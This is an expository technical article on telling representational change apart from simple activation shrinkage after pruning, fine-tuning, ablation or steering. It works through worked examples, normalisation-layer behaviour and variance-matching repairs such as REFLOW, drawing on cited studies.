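# Telling Representational Change from Activation Shrinkage in Neural Network Interventions

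## Size and structure in a network's activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, one per unit, called its activations. Researchers who want to understand a network, or to make it smaller or better behaved, often alter it and compare its activations before and after. The activations can differ for two reasons, and many common measurements respond to both. The alteration may have rearranged the activations for different inputs relative to one another, so that two photographs that had very different activations now have nearly the same ones. Or it may have made every activation smaller while leaving the arrangement the same.

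Pruning and fine-tuning are two common ways to alter a network. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero so that the network needs less storage and computation. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) express this as multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones. Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule for choosing the mask, removes the weights closest to zero. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new data or a new objective. It can change every weight, so its effect on the activations can take any form.

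Ablation replaces the output of a chosen unit, direction or layer with zero, or with a constant such as its average over many inputs. The researcher looks at what the network then fails to do and infers what the missing part contributed. Steering adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations while the network runs, without changing its weights. The vector often comes from contrasting two kinds of input. For instance, adding the average activation on polite text minus the average on rude text is meant to make the output more polite.

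### The activation matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the matrix of its activations on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. X is this matrix before an intervention and Y is the matrix after it, with the same inputs in the same order.

The norm of X, written ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The mean μ is the average row. The variance is the average squared distance of a row from μ. A simple identity connects them:

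‖X‖² / n = ‖μ‖² + variance

A fall in the norm can therefore come from a smaller mean, a smaller variance, or both. The variance equals half the average squared distance between two rows drawn at random. Because it averages over all pairs of inputs, it can't be used to work out which pairs moved.

### Four ways to alter it

Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number, Y = cX. When c is below 1, this is pure activation shrinkage. A mean shift adds the same vector b to every row. A rotation, Y = XQ, turns all the points about the origin. Here Q is an orthogonal matrix, a type that also includes reflections and reorderings of the units. Relative distances can also change, with some pairs of inputs moving closer together compared with other pairs. Klabunde and colleagues set out what scaling, mean shifts and rotations each preserve.

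| Change | Distances between inputs | Ratios of those distances | Angles seen from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | all multiplied by c | same | same |
| Mean shift | same | same | different |
| Rotation | same | same | same |
| Change in relative distances | different | different | usually different |

A mean shift can change the angles between activations without changing the distances between them. For example, two inputs with activations (3, 0) and (−3, 0) point in opposite directions. Adding (10, 0) to both moves them to (13, 0) and (7, 0), which point in the same direction but are still 6 apart.

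Researchers usually reserve the term representational change for the last row of the table. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give the standard argument for this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Networks trained from different random starts need not put their units in the same order, so a useful comparison shouldn't depend on that order. They argue that it shouldn't depend on rotation either, because if the initial weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals. Distances among inputs, however, are similar across random starts and useful in other tasks. The paper gives much less argument about uniform scaling, stating only that they expect a similarity index to be unaffected by it.

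*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes two steps commonly used to prepare activation matrices for comparison. Centring the columns removes a mean shift, and dividing by the norm removes overall scale. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, takes both steps and then finds the best rotation of one matrix onto the other before measuring the remaining distance. Some similarity scores have one or more of these steps built in.

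Researchers disagree about how to treat shrinkage that differs by direction. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues wanted to disregard every invertible linear map, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo it. On that view, shrinking one direction of activation space to a hundredth of its length does not count as a change. Kornblith and colleagues object that the relative size of directions carries information. They also prove that an index that disregards all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank matrix when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Their position has largely shaped later practice, including the definition used from here on, in which uniform shrinkage is a change of size and uneven shrinkage is a change of geometry.

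### Why the boundary is a convention

Scaling, shifting or rotating a layer's activations X can still change what the rest of the network computes. Suppose the next layer multiplies X by weights W, adds a bias β and applies a nonlinear function. Kornblith and colleagues point out that multiplying X by an invertible matrix A leaves the output unchanged if the weights become A⁻¹W. An intervention on X rarely includes this change to the weights, so the next layer usually applies its old weights to altered inputs.

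Suppose a unit has weight 1 and bias −1.5, and outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. An incoming activation of 2 gives an output of 0.5. Halving the activation makes the sum −0.5, so the unit outputs zero, even though the geometry of the previous layer is intact. A mean shift changes the sum by a fixed amount and can have the same effect. A rotation moves the signal into directions that the unit weights differently.

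Rotation may also fail to be a neutral change because individual axes can carry meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", where a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes. A milder effect occurs in ordinary language models, most of which are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a transformer's residual stream as the running vector that each attention or feed-forward layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Theory suggests that the individual coordinates of this vector should have no special significance. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they do, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension.

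Rotating or rescaling a layer's activations is therefore irrelevant to how inputs are arranged in that layer, but it matters for an intervention's effect on the output.

### Why a norm or a distance is ambiguous

Suppose a layer of two units has the activations A = (3, 0), B = (−3, 0), C = (0, 4) and D = (0, −4) on four inputs. An intervention then moves A and B to the origin and leaves C and D unchanged. This is a drastic reorganisation, because any later layer that depends only on this one now produces the same output for A and B. The table compares this intervention with several changes that preserve the arrangement.

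| Matrix after the intervention | Norm | Euclidean distance from X | Distance A–B divided by distance C–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 7.07 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 X | 5.66 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 X | 2.83 | 4.24 | 0.75 |
| X rotated by 90° | 7.07 | 10.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 X, rotated by about 37° | 5.66 | 4.24 | 0.75 |
| A and B merged at the origin | 5.66 | 4.24 | 0 |

Merging A and B lowers the norm exactly as much as shrinking everything to 0.8 of its size. The variance is also the same for both interventions, at 64% of the original, because the mean is zero throughout. The Euclidean distance between X and Y, which is the norm of their difference, does distinguish these two, but it is the same for the merger as for a uniform shrinkage to 0.4. The largest distance in the table, 10, is for a rotation that moved no input relative to any other.

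Together, the norm and the Euclidean distance distinguish the merger from a pure shrinkage, in which the norm falls by exactly the Euclidean distance (7.07 − 5.66 = 1.41). But the fifth row, a shrinkage combined with a rotation, has the same two values as the merger. Only the last column, a ratio of distances among inputs, separates them.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that divide activations by a measure of their spread. The source of that measure determines whether earlier shrinkage reaches later layers.

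Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the version now called BatchNorm. For each unit, the layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain γ and bias β. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored values, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an input to depend on that input alone:

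z = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the unit's stored mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything except x is fixed, so the layer is a linear map that preserves shrinkage. If x shrinks to cx, the variance of z is multiplied by c². Saikumar and Varghese derive the same result for pruned networks, where the variance ratio after the layer equals the ratio before it.

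The stored mean causes a second effect, which is that uniformly scaling the activations also shifts the mean of the outputs. Suppose a unit's activations run from 8 to 12, with a stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 2, a gain of 1 and no bias. The outputs run from −1 to 1. Halving the activations, so that they run from 4 to 6, gives outputs from −3 to −2. The spread has halved, as expected, but the centre has also moved from 0 to −2.5.

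LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed, computes its mean and standard deviation afresh for each input, across all the units of the layer, at test time as in training. If every activation for an input halves, the mean and standard deviation halve as well and the output is the same as before. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

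RMS(a) = √( (a₁² + … + aₚ²) / p )

This divisor also scales with its input, so uniform shrinkage cancels. Ba and colleagues list batch normalisation as likewise unaffected by rescaling the whole dataset. That is true when the layer recomputes its statistics from the rescaled data, but not when it uses stored statistics, as it does at test time.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide each input's activations by that input's own divisor, so they cancel shrinkage that differs from input to input as well as uniform shrinkage. For example, an intervention that halves the activations of every second input changes the relative distances in X but does not change the normalised activations. Ioffe and Szegedy considered normalising over a single example but decided against it because it discards the absolute scale of the activations.

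Normalization cancels shrinkage only if every unit in the normalization layer's input shrinks by the same factor. Shrinkage of only some units survives. LayerNorm removes a mean shift only if it is equal in every unit, and RMSNorm does not remove it even then. In a transformer, the input to normalization is the entire residual stream, so uniformly shrinking one layer's output can change the stream's direction. Suppose the stream holds (3, 0) and a layer adds (0, 4), for a total of (3, 4). Halving the total leaves its direction unchanged, and RMSNorm cancels the difference. Halving only the added part gives (3, 2), which has a different direction, and RMSNorm cannot restore the original because it divides every unit by the same number.

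*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that rescaling cancels only while the constant ε is negligible, a condition that fails once activations shrink far enough. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) similarly treats the insensitivity of normalised networks to weight scale as a strong idealisation, which biases, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer all break.

### What a volume change can look like

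Suppose a researcher prunes a network and counts how many units in a layer have an activation above 1. Before pruning, four units have activations of 0.5, 1.1, 1.2 and 3, so the count is three. After pruning, the count is one. Multiplying all four original activations by 0.8 would also reduce the count to one, since it gives 0.4, 0.88, 0.96 and 2.4. The lower count therefore doesn't show that pruning focused the network on its essential units.

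The opposite error, mistaking smaller activations for lost information, matters for how people repair pruned networks. Saikumar and Varghese note that the usual explanation for a pruned network's poor accuracy is the removal of critical weights. They recovered much of the accuracy by recomputing the stored BatchNorm statistics without changing the surviving weights. Those weights could therefore still support many of the distinctions the pruned network had failed to make.

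Claims about fine-tuning have the same problem. Researchers often describe a feature as a direction in activation space along which activations vary with some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Suppose French texts score 1.2 along that direction, other texts score 0.2, and a detector fires on scores above 1. If fine-tuning halves the scores to 0.6 and 0.1, a detector with a threshold of 0.3 separates the texts as well as the old one did. The old detector, however, no longer fires on any of them, and its readings would be consistent with a report that fine-tuning removed the feature.

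## How pruning drains variance, and what restoring it recovers

Pruned networks show how much damage activation shrinkage alone can do, because a short calculation predicts the shrinkage and a repair that takes little compute reverses much of the damage. The damage that remains gives a first, rough indication of how far pruning has also changed the structure of the activations.

### Why deleting weights lowers variance

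Before normalisation and the nonlinear function, a unit's activation x is a weighted sum of activations h from the previous layer. If those inputs are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

Var(x) = w₁² Var(h₁) + … + wₚ² Var(hₚ)

No term is negative, so deleting a weight can only lower the total. Saikumar and Varghese use this formula to explain why pruned networks have small activations.

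How much variance a unit loses depends on which weights pruning deletes. Suppose the unit's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero and its inputs all have the same variance. The table gives the variance left at several levels of sparsity (the fraction of weights deleted).

| Sparsity | Variance left after deleting the smallest weights | Variance left after deleting weights at random |
|---|---|---|
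| 40% | 96% | 60% |
| 50% | 93% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% | 20% |
| 90% | 44% | 10% |

Magnitude pruning costs a single layer little variance until sparsity is high, because small weights contribute very little once squared.

### Correlated inputs and ReLU networks

Saikumar and Varghese assume that a unit's inputs are independent and have mean zero. Most image networks break the second assumption because they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If the sum entering a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58.

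The variance formula still holds when a unit's inputs have a non-zero mean, but deleting weights then shifts the unit's average activation as well as reducing its spread. A pruned ReLU network therefore has a mean shift to correct along with the shrinkage.

Correlation between inputs is a more serious problem. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, give the general formula, in which e is the part of the sum that the deleted weights contributed:

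Var(x − e) = Var(x) + Var(e) − 2 Cov(x, e)

The variance falls only if twice the covariance of x and e exceeds the variance of e. Suppose a unit has two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. With weights of 1 and 1, the sum has variance 3.8, and deleting one weight reduces it to 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the inputs nearly cancel and the variance is 0.2. Deleting one weight raises it to 1, five times the original.

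Whether pruning shrinks activations in a real network therefore has to be measured. Zhan and colleagues measured the variance of each channel, the group of units in a convolutional layer that apply the same filter at different places in an image. At high sparsity, many channels lost most of their variance while others in the same layer kept much of theirs. The formula for uncorrelated inputs correctly predicts that activations usually shrink, but uneven shrinkage also alters their geometry.

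### How the loss grows with depth

BatchNorm at test time divides by the spread it stored before pruning, so it passes the loss on to the next layer. Let η be the share of variance that survives one layer's own pruning. The next layer starts from a smaller input and loses a further share, so the shares multiply. Saikumar and Varghese give the example of a network that keeps 0.9 of its variance at each of 25 layers:

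0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072

The standard deviation at the last layer is then about 27% of its original value. The paper defines η as the ratio of a layer's variance after pruning to its variance before, so η already includes the variance lost in earlier layers. The product is correct only if η reflects each layer's own loss of variance.

ReLU layers make the multiplication approximate. Suppose a BatchNorm layer's output is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and pruning halves the standard deviation without changing the mean, which leaves 25% of the variance. The ReLU's output then keeps 32% of its original variance if the mean is 1, but only 2% if the mean is −1, because values from the narrower distribution are rarely above zero.

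A classifier can fail completely at the end of this process even if it still responds slightly differently to each input. Its last layer computes a score for each class by adding a constant to a part that varies with the input. Once the varying part is small enough, the constants determine which score is highest, and the classifier predicts the same class for nearly every input.

### Signal collapse in image classifiers

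Saikumar and Varghese call this failure signal collapse. They found it while investigating why compute-intensive pruning methods outperform magnitude pruning. These methods estimate how much each weight affects the network's error, delete the weights that matter least, and adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Their experiment separated the choice of which weights to delete from the adjustment of the rest in MobileNet, a small image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs.

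Choosing which weights to remove by their estimated effect, without adjusting the rest, improved on magnitude pruning by at most about 2%. Almost all of the advantage came from the adjustment, which worked about as well after magnitude pruning. CHITA, one of the compute-intensive methods, removed nearly the same weights as magnitude pruning; their masks differed in about 0.01% of entries. Random deletion did much worse than any of these methods, so the choice of weights matters a great deal, although sensible rules mostly select the same ones.

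The variance ratio is a layer's variance after pruning divided by its variance before. With magnitude pruning at 40% sparsity, MobileNet's ratio stayed near 1 in every layer. At 90% sparsity, it fell below 0.1 after layer 22. CHITA's adjustment of the surviving weights kept the ratio higher in most layers at 80% sparsity, though a few deep layers still lost variance.

These ratios are an imperfect measure of how well a layer separates inputs, because the calculation pools activations across units as well as inputs. If each unit had a different fixed output, the pooled variance would be above zero even though the layer responded identically to every input. The network's predictions are more direct evidence. Saikumar and Varghese pruned ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, which they tested on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. At 90% sparsity, the pruned network assigned over 99.4% of the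 test images to a single class, whereas the unpruned network had spread its predictions evenly across the classes.

### What re-estimating the statistics recovers

Their repair, REFLOW, passes 50 batches of 128 training images through the pruned network and stores the new mean and variance of each unit in the BatchNorm layers. It changes no weights, gains or biases and uses no labels. Each BatchNorm output then has about the same mean and variance on the training images as before pruning. Because the method restores the variance by design, the test is whether accuracy also recovers.

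The share of lost accuracy that the repair recovers is

(repaired − pruned) / (unpruned − pruned)

For MobileNet at 80% sparsity, the share is (43.37 − 0.11) / (71.96 − 0.11), or about 60%. The table gives the share for several of the published results.

| Network | Sparsity | Pruned accuracy | After REFLOW | Unpruned accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 60% | 41.94 | 67.83 | 71.96 | 86% |
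| MobileNet | 70% | 6.78 | 61.54 | 71.96 | 84% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 0.11 | 43.37 | 71.96 | 60% |
| ResNet-20 | 70% | 78.79 | 86.65 | 91.57 | 62% |
| ResNet-20 | 80% | 54.01 | 78.50 | 91.57 | 65% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 11.79 | 49.16 | 91.57 | 47% |

At the highest sparsities in the table, REFLOW also outperformed CHITA's adjusted weights, which reached 29.78% on MobileNet and 15.60% on ResNet-20. Some larger ImageNet classifiers recovered even more at 80% sparsity. ResNet-152 rose from 0.9% to 68.2%, and ResNeXt-101 from about 4% to 78.9%.

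Saikumar and Varghese also re-estimated the layers of an 80% sparse MobileNet one at a time. Accuracy rose early when they started from the last layer, but when they started from the first, it barely rose until they reached the deep layers. Much of the signal that had shrunk in the earlier layers was thus still usable once the last layers amplified it.

They call signal collapse the root cause of the accuracy loss in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that it acts in addition to the removal of important weights. The results support the second claim, because re-estimation recovers most of the loss in five of the six rows above but leaves ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity 42 points short of the unpruned network.

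### Why the remainder is a rough measure of damage

The unrecovered share, 40% for MobileNet at 80% sparsity and 53% for ResNet-20 at 90%, may understate the structural damage, because re-estimation does more than reverse a uniform shrinkage. It gives every unit its own divisor, which changes the relative distances between inputs where units shrank by different amounts. It also corrects the mean shift. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from repaired geometry.

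Other effects make the remainder too large. Poor estimates of the new statistics can reduce accuracy, as when REFLOW with small batches left MobileNet less accurate at 40% and 50% sparsity than it was with no repair. When a unit has almost stopped responding, its output is divided by a tiny number, which amplifies any noise it still produces. Later layers also keep their old weights, so a distinction between inputs can survive in one layer without affecting the output.

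Zhan, Hu and He (2026), in *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, show that repair without labels can leave a pruned network far less accurate than its surviving connections allow. They pruned ResNet-50 to 92.5% sparsity on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The best repair without labels reached 25.96% accuracy, while one pass through the training data with labels, updating only the surviving weights, reached 71.49%. This doesn't prove that pruning left the network's original distinctions between classes intact, because training can build new ones.

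How much a repair can recover depends on where the deletions fall as well as on overall sparsity. The same study compared two ways of dividing a fixed number of deletions among the layers: ERK, which allocates them by each layer's shape, and LAMP, which allocates them by estimated distortion. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, accuracy after repair was 70.24% with ERK and 79.92% with LAMP. On CIFAR-100, ERK did better for ResNet-34. Recovered accuracy doesn't show that the repaired network uses the same features or circuits as it did before pruning.

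### Matching variance by rescaling

REFLOW is one form of variance matching. In the general method, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, measures the mean μ and variance v of the activations before and after the intervention, and replaces Y with

Y′ = μ_X + √(v_X / v_Y) (Y − μ_Y)

before passing it to the next layer. With a single factor for the whole layer, this step leaves the layer's geometry unchanged, and any recovery comes from correcting size and mean shift. With a separate factor for each unit, the step can also alter relative distances. Running the layer-wide version first makes it possible to attribute the additional recovery to the uneven scaling.

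The method can also be reversed by keeping all the weights of the unpruned network and scaling down each layer's activations to match the variances in the pruned one. This measures how much accuracy the network loses from shrinkage alone.

In 2022, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced REPAIR, an early repair of this kind, for interpolated networks, whose weights are the average of two trained networks' weights. Averaging shrinks activations without deleting anything. Suppose a linear unit receives the same inputs in both networks, and its activations in the two have equal variance and correlation r. The averaged unit then has (1 + r)/2 of that variance, so a correlation of 0.4 leaves 70%. Zhan and colleagues describe REPAIR as rescaling the activations to match reference statistics. Pruning studies have since adopted it.

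### When channels are almost dead

*Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* examines how finely to match variance. Suppose pruning leaves one channel with a quarter of its variance and another with all of it. Scaling both channels' activations by about 1.26 restores their average variance, but undercorrects the first channel and overcorrects the second. Separate factors of 2 and 1 restore the variance of each.

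Separate factors fail if a channel is almost dead. A channel whose variance has dropped from 1 to 0.0001 needs a factor of 100, and most of what that factor amplifies may be noise. Zhan, Chen and Hu therefore pull each factor towards 1 by an amount that depends on how much variance the channel has left:

s = v / (v + λ)

final factor = s × (matching factor) + (1 − s)

Here v is the channel's variance after pruning, and λ is the median of these variances in the layer. If λ is 0.1, the nearly dead channel gets a factor of about 1.1 instead of 100, and a channel with a variance of 0.4 gets 1.46 instead of 1.58. After rescaling, the method corrects each channel's mean and then re-estimates the BatchNorm statistics.

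On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, the variants performed as follows. The unpruned network's accuracy was 93.33%.

| Repair before re-estimating BatchNorm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.11 |
| One factor per layer | 39.42 |
| One factor per channel, unmodified | 29.30 |
| One factor per channel, pulled towards 1, with mean correction | 55.59 |

The paper describes its layer-wide baseline as REFLOW-style. REFLOW itself only re-estimates the BatchNorm statistics, so the first row matches it more closely.

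The BatchNorm formula predicts the near-tie between the first and third rows, because re-estimating a channel's statistics cancels any constant factor. Full re-estimation already matches each channel's variance. By the same argument, the factors in the second and fourth rows should also have cancelled, but they raised accuracy by 10 and 26 points.

Something must therefore have prevented full cancellation. The small constant ε in the BatchNorm formula could have done so for channels with very little variance. Re-estimation may also have been incomplete. BatchNorm software usually keeps a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch, so about 12% of the starting value would remain after the 20 batches used here. Zhan and colleagues report that the gap between methods narrowed as they used more batches, which fits this explanation. A result from their follow-up study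 fits it too. Correcting each channel's mean before re-estimation should also have had no effect, but it reduced the accuracy of a 92.5% sparse ResNet-50 from 20.72% to 11.79%.

The benefit also varies widely between networks. VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections around its layers, reached 38.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity with re-estimation alone, but 29.62% with the full method. In the follow-up, the better of two versions of the method beat re-estimation in all 54 main comparisons, by an average of 17.4 points, but on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet the gain was under 2 points at every sparsity. If this kind of repair fails, that is weak evidence that pruning destroyed the structure, because the result depends heavily on how the repair treats weak channels and how long the re-estimation runs.

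### Matching variance by subsampling

Rescaling changes the activations and can amplify noise. Subsampling avoids this by selecting units or inputs whose variances already match. To compare units before and after pruning, a researcher sorts both sets into bins by variance, then randomly removes units from whichever set has more in each bin until the counts are equal. The researcher computes the measure of interest on the remaining units and repeats the process with new random selections to see how much the result varies.

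Neuroscientists developed a version of this procedure for a similar problem. Mark Churchland and colleagues (2010) asked whether neurons in the cortex respond less variably from trial to trial once a stimulus appears. They measured variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. A stimulus also changes firing rates, which could alter the Fano factor on its own. They therefore discarded data points at random until the distribution of mean rates was the same at every moment, a step they called mean-matching, and found that variability still declined after the stimulus appeared.

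In a pruned network, the procedure can only match units within the range of variances that both conditions share. If pruning has reduced nearly every unit to a tenth of its variance, very few pairs are available. The pruned units that do match may be the ones that pruning damaged least, in which case comparing only them would understate the change in the layer as a whole. Subsampling also can't repair the network, which needs all of its units to run. It can show whether a measured difference between two sets of activations persists at equal variance, but not how much accuracy the network would regain from repair.

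### Networks with LayerNorm

LayerNorm and RMSNorm, unlike BatchNorm, store no statistics to re-estimate after pruning. Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *Cut Less, Fold More* when they compared magnitude pruning with folding on over a thousand trained networks. Both methods remove whole units, but folding does so by grouping units with similar weights and replacing each group with its average.

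In convolutional networks, the BatchNorm statistics were re-estimated after both pruning and folding to isolate structural effects. Folding usually gave higher accuracy, especially when many units were removed. Because both methods received the same correction for shrinkage, this gap is better evidence of a structural difference than a gap in uncorrected accuracy would be. It is not conclusive, because pruning and folding may leave different numbers of nearly dead channels.

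For vision transformers, which use LayerNorm, the paper reports results after a "LayerNorm reset". A figure caption describes this step as fine-tuning only the LayerNorm layers, which means training their gains and biases. This training can strengthen useful units and suppress harmful ones, so it may repair more than shrinkage. Accuracy regained this way therefore doesn't mean the same thing as accuracy regained by REFLOW.

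Saukh and colleagues applied no correction to small language models of the LLaMA family. In one 60-million-parameter model, removing half the units in each feed-forward block raised perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts text better) from 32.1 to 398.6 with pruning and to 221.3 with folding. Outdated BatchNorm statistics can't explain this damage, because these models use RMSNorm. Shrinkage of a block's output may still contribute by changing the direction of the residual stream.

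### Rescaling controls in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, activations feed back into the same layer at each time step, so an error in their size can grow with every step. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (Senthil and Chaudhuri, 2026) tests a rule called noise-prune on such networks. The rule keeps each connection with a probability based on its strength and on how the two neurons it joins fluctuate together when the network receives random noise. It then divides each surviving weight by that probability, so that the connection's average strength over many random prunings stays the same. For example, a connection with a one-in-four chance of survival becomes four times as strong if it survives.

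Noise-prune might have worked only because it restores the total strength of the network's connections. To test this, Senthil and Chaudhuri applied simpler forms of rescaling to magnitude pruning. They measured retention, the pruned network's accuracy relative to the unpruned one, on eight cognitive tasks and averaged it over sparsities from 10% to 80%. The values marked "about" are calculated from differences the paper reports.

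| How connections were chosen | What happened to the survivors | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | unchanged | about 0.69 |
| Largest weights | all divided by the fraction kept (density-matched) | 0.081 |
| Largest weights | all scaled to restore total absolute weight (weight-matched) | 0.352 |
| Largest weights | each neuron's total incoming weight restored | 0.351 |
| At random | unchanged | about 0.09 |
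| At random | each divided by its survival probability | 0.652 |
| At random, favouring large weights | each divided by its survival probability | about 0.86 |
| Noise-prune | each divided by its survival probability | 0.862 |

Rescaling helped a great deal after uniformly random deletion but did severe harm after magnitude pruning. This is probably because random survivors are a representative sample of the original weights, so dividing them by the fraction kept restores a neuron's expected input. Magnitude pruning keeps the weights that already supplied most of the input. If the weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half removes about 20% of the total absolute weight and, with uncorrelated inputs, about 7% of the variance. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1.04 would restore the variance, but the weight-matched control multiplies them by about 1.25 and the density-matched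 control by 2.

Senthil and Chaudhuri conclude that restoring the network's overall drive doesn't explain noise-prune's advantage. Their controls rule out the idea that just any global increase in strength would help. But the controls match the weights rather than the activations, and they probably make the activations too large after magnitude pruning. A control that matched activation variance would more fairly test whether activation size alone accounts for the difference.

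Excessive strengthening also limited noise-prune. At 80% sparsity, the rule raised the spectral abscissa, a measure of how close a network's dynamics are to instability, from 1.09 to 2.09. Capping the strengthening of any connection at a factor of about 3.7 roughly halved this rise and increased average retention by 0.027.

### A case where pruning improves performance

Pruning harms the network in all of these experiments, and the open question is how much of the harm comes from shrinkage. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) reports a setting where pruning helps. Value-based agents learn to estimate the future reward of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained such agents on Atari games and gradually deleted up to 95% of their weights during training,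 removing the smallest ones. With widened networks, the pruned agents scored about 60% higher than the standard unpruned network when trained with the DQN algorithm, and about 50% higher with the Rainbow algorithm.

In four games that the researchers examined closely, the pruned networks had smaller weights, less variable reward estimates and fewer inactive units than the dense ones. They also had a higher effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for nearly all of a matrix's spread. Shrinking every entry by the same factor leaves effective rank unchanged, so the pruned and dense networks differed in more than scale. The measurements don't show which difference improved the scores. Smaller weights might have made training steadier, which might then have raised the effective rank.

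Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing pruning with penalising large weights and with pushing the norm of the parameters towards 1. They also tested periodically resetting the network and reinitialising its inactive units, both of which are meant to keep it able to learn. Pruning outperformed all four methods at every network width, and they concluded that normalisation can't be the whole explanation. However, none of the four gives a dense network the same weight norm as the pruned one throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from smaller weights.

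They also tested the pattern of surviving connections on its own by taking the final mask of a pruned network, restoring the original starting weights and training again with the mask fixed from the beginning. This network did worse than both the gradually pruned network and the unpruned one. The benefit therefore depended on deleting weights gradually during training, when the norm and the structure were changing together. Training a dense network while rescaling its weights at each step to the pruned network's norm would show how much of the benefit smaller weights can produce alone.

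## What each measure of geometry detects

Restoring a pruned network's variance shows how much of its accuracy depended on activation size, but not how the arrangement of the inputs changed. To measure that change, researchers compare the activation matrices from before (X) and after (Y) an intervention. Each of the many scores they can use is sensitive to some kinds of change and unaffected by others.

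### Three interventions with the same norm

Suppose a layer of two units has the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) on four inputs. The first two inputs belong to one class and the last two to another. The first axis therefore separates the classes, and the second varies only within them. The squared norm is 20, and each of these interventions lowers it to 16:

- Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by 0.894.
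- Deletion sets the second axis to zero.
- Class-axis shrinkage multiplies the first axis by 0.866 and leaves the second as it was.

The mean is zero throughout, so the variance ratio is 0.8 in all three cases. Neither the norm nor the variance can distinguish them.

The ratio of within-class to between-class variance measures how well the classes are separated, with a lower ratio meaning clearer separation. Before any intervention, the variance within each class is 1 and the variance between the two class averages is 4, so the ratio is 0.25. Uniform scaling leaves the ratio at 0.25, deletion lowers it to 0, and class-axis shrinkage raises it to 0.33.

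### Fitting one matrix to the other

The simplest test for pure shrinkage is to predict Y by multiplying X by a single number c. The best choice of c, and the fraction of Y it leaves unexplained, are

c = ⟨X, Y⟩ / ‖X‖²

‖Y − cX‖² / ‖Y‖² = 1 − cos²(X, Y)

Here ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and cos(X, Y) is ⟨X, Y⟩ divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. Uniform scaling leaves 0% unexplained, deletion leaves 20%, and class-axis shrinkage leaves 0.36%.

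This fit compares X and Y entry by entry, so each column of Y must belong to the same unit as the matching column of X. Most similarity scores come from work on separately trained networks, whose units lack this correspondence. An intervention on a single network preserves the correspondence unless it removes or reorders units.

If a scale factor alone leaves a residual, the researcher can also allow a mean shift, then a rotation, then any linear map. The table gives the percentage of ‖Y‖² left unexplained at each step. It also includes two more interventions on the same four inputs.

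| Intervention | Scale | Scale and shift | Scale, shift and rotation | Any linear map and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform scaling, a quarter turn and a shift of (1, 0) | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-axis shrinkage | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Deletion | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Swapping the activations of the first two inputs | 36 | 36 | 36 | 20 |

The step at which the residual falls shows the kind of change. In the second row, the shift removes 20% of the residual and the rotation removes the rest, so the geometry is intact even though the scalar fit removes nothing. Any residual left after the rotation is representational change. If a linear map then removes it, the intervention stretched, shrank or mixed directions in the same way for every input. The swap leaves a residual even after the linear map, because it moved two inputs and left the others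 in place, which no linear map can do here.

The 0.36% for class-axis shrinkage looks negligible partly because it is a percentage of Y, which is still mostly X after a mild intervention. Even a poor account of the change therefore leaves little of Y unexplained. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) instead divide the unexplained part by ‖Y − X‖², the size of the change. By that measure, a single scale factor leaves 20% of the class-axis shrinkage and 80% of the deletion unexplained.

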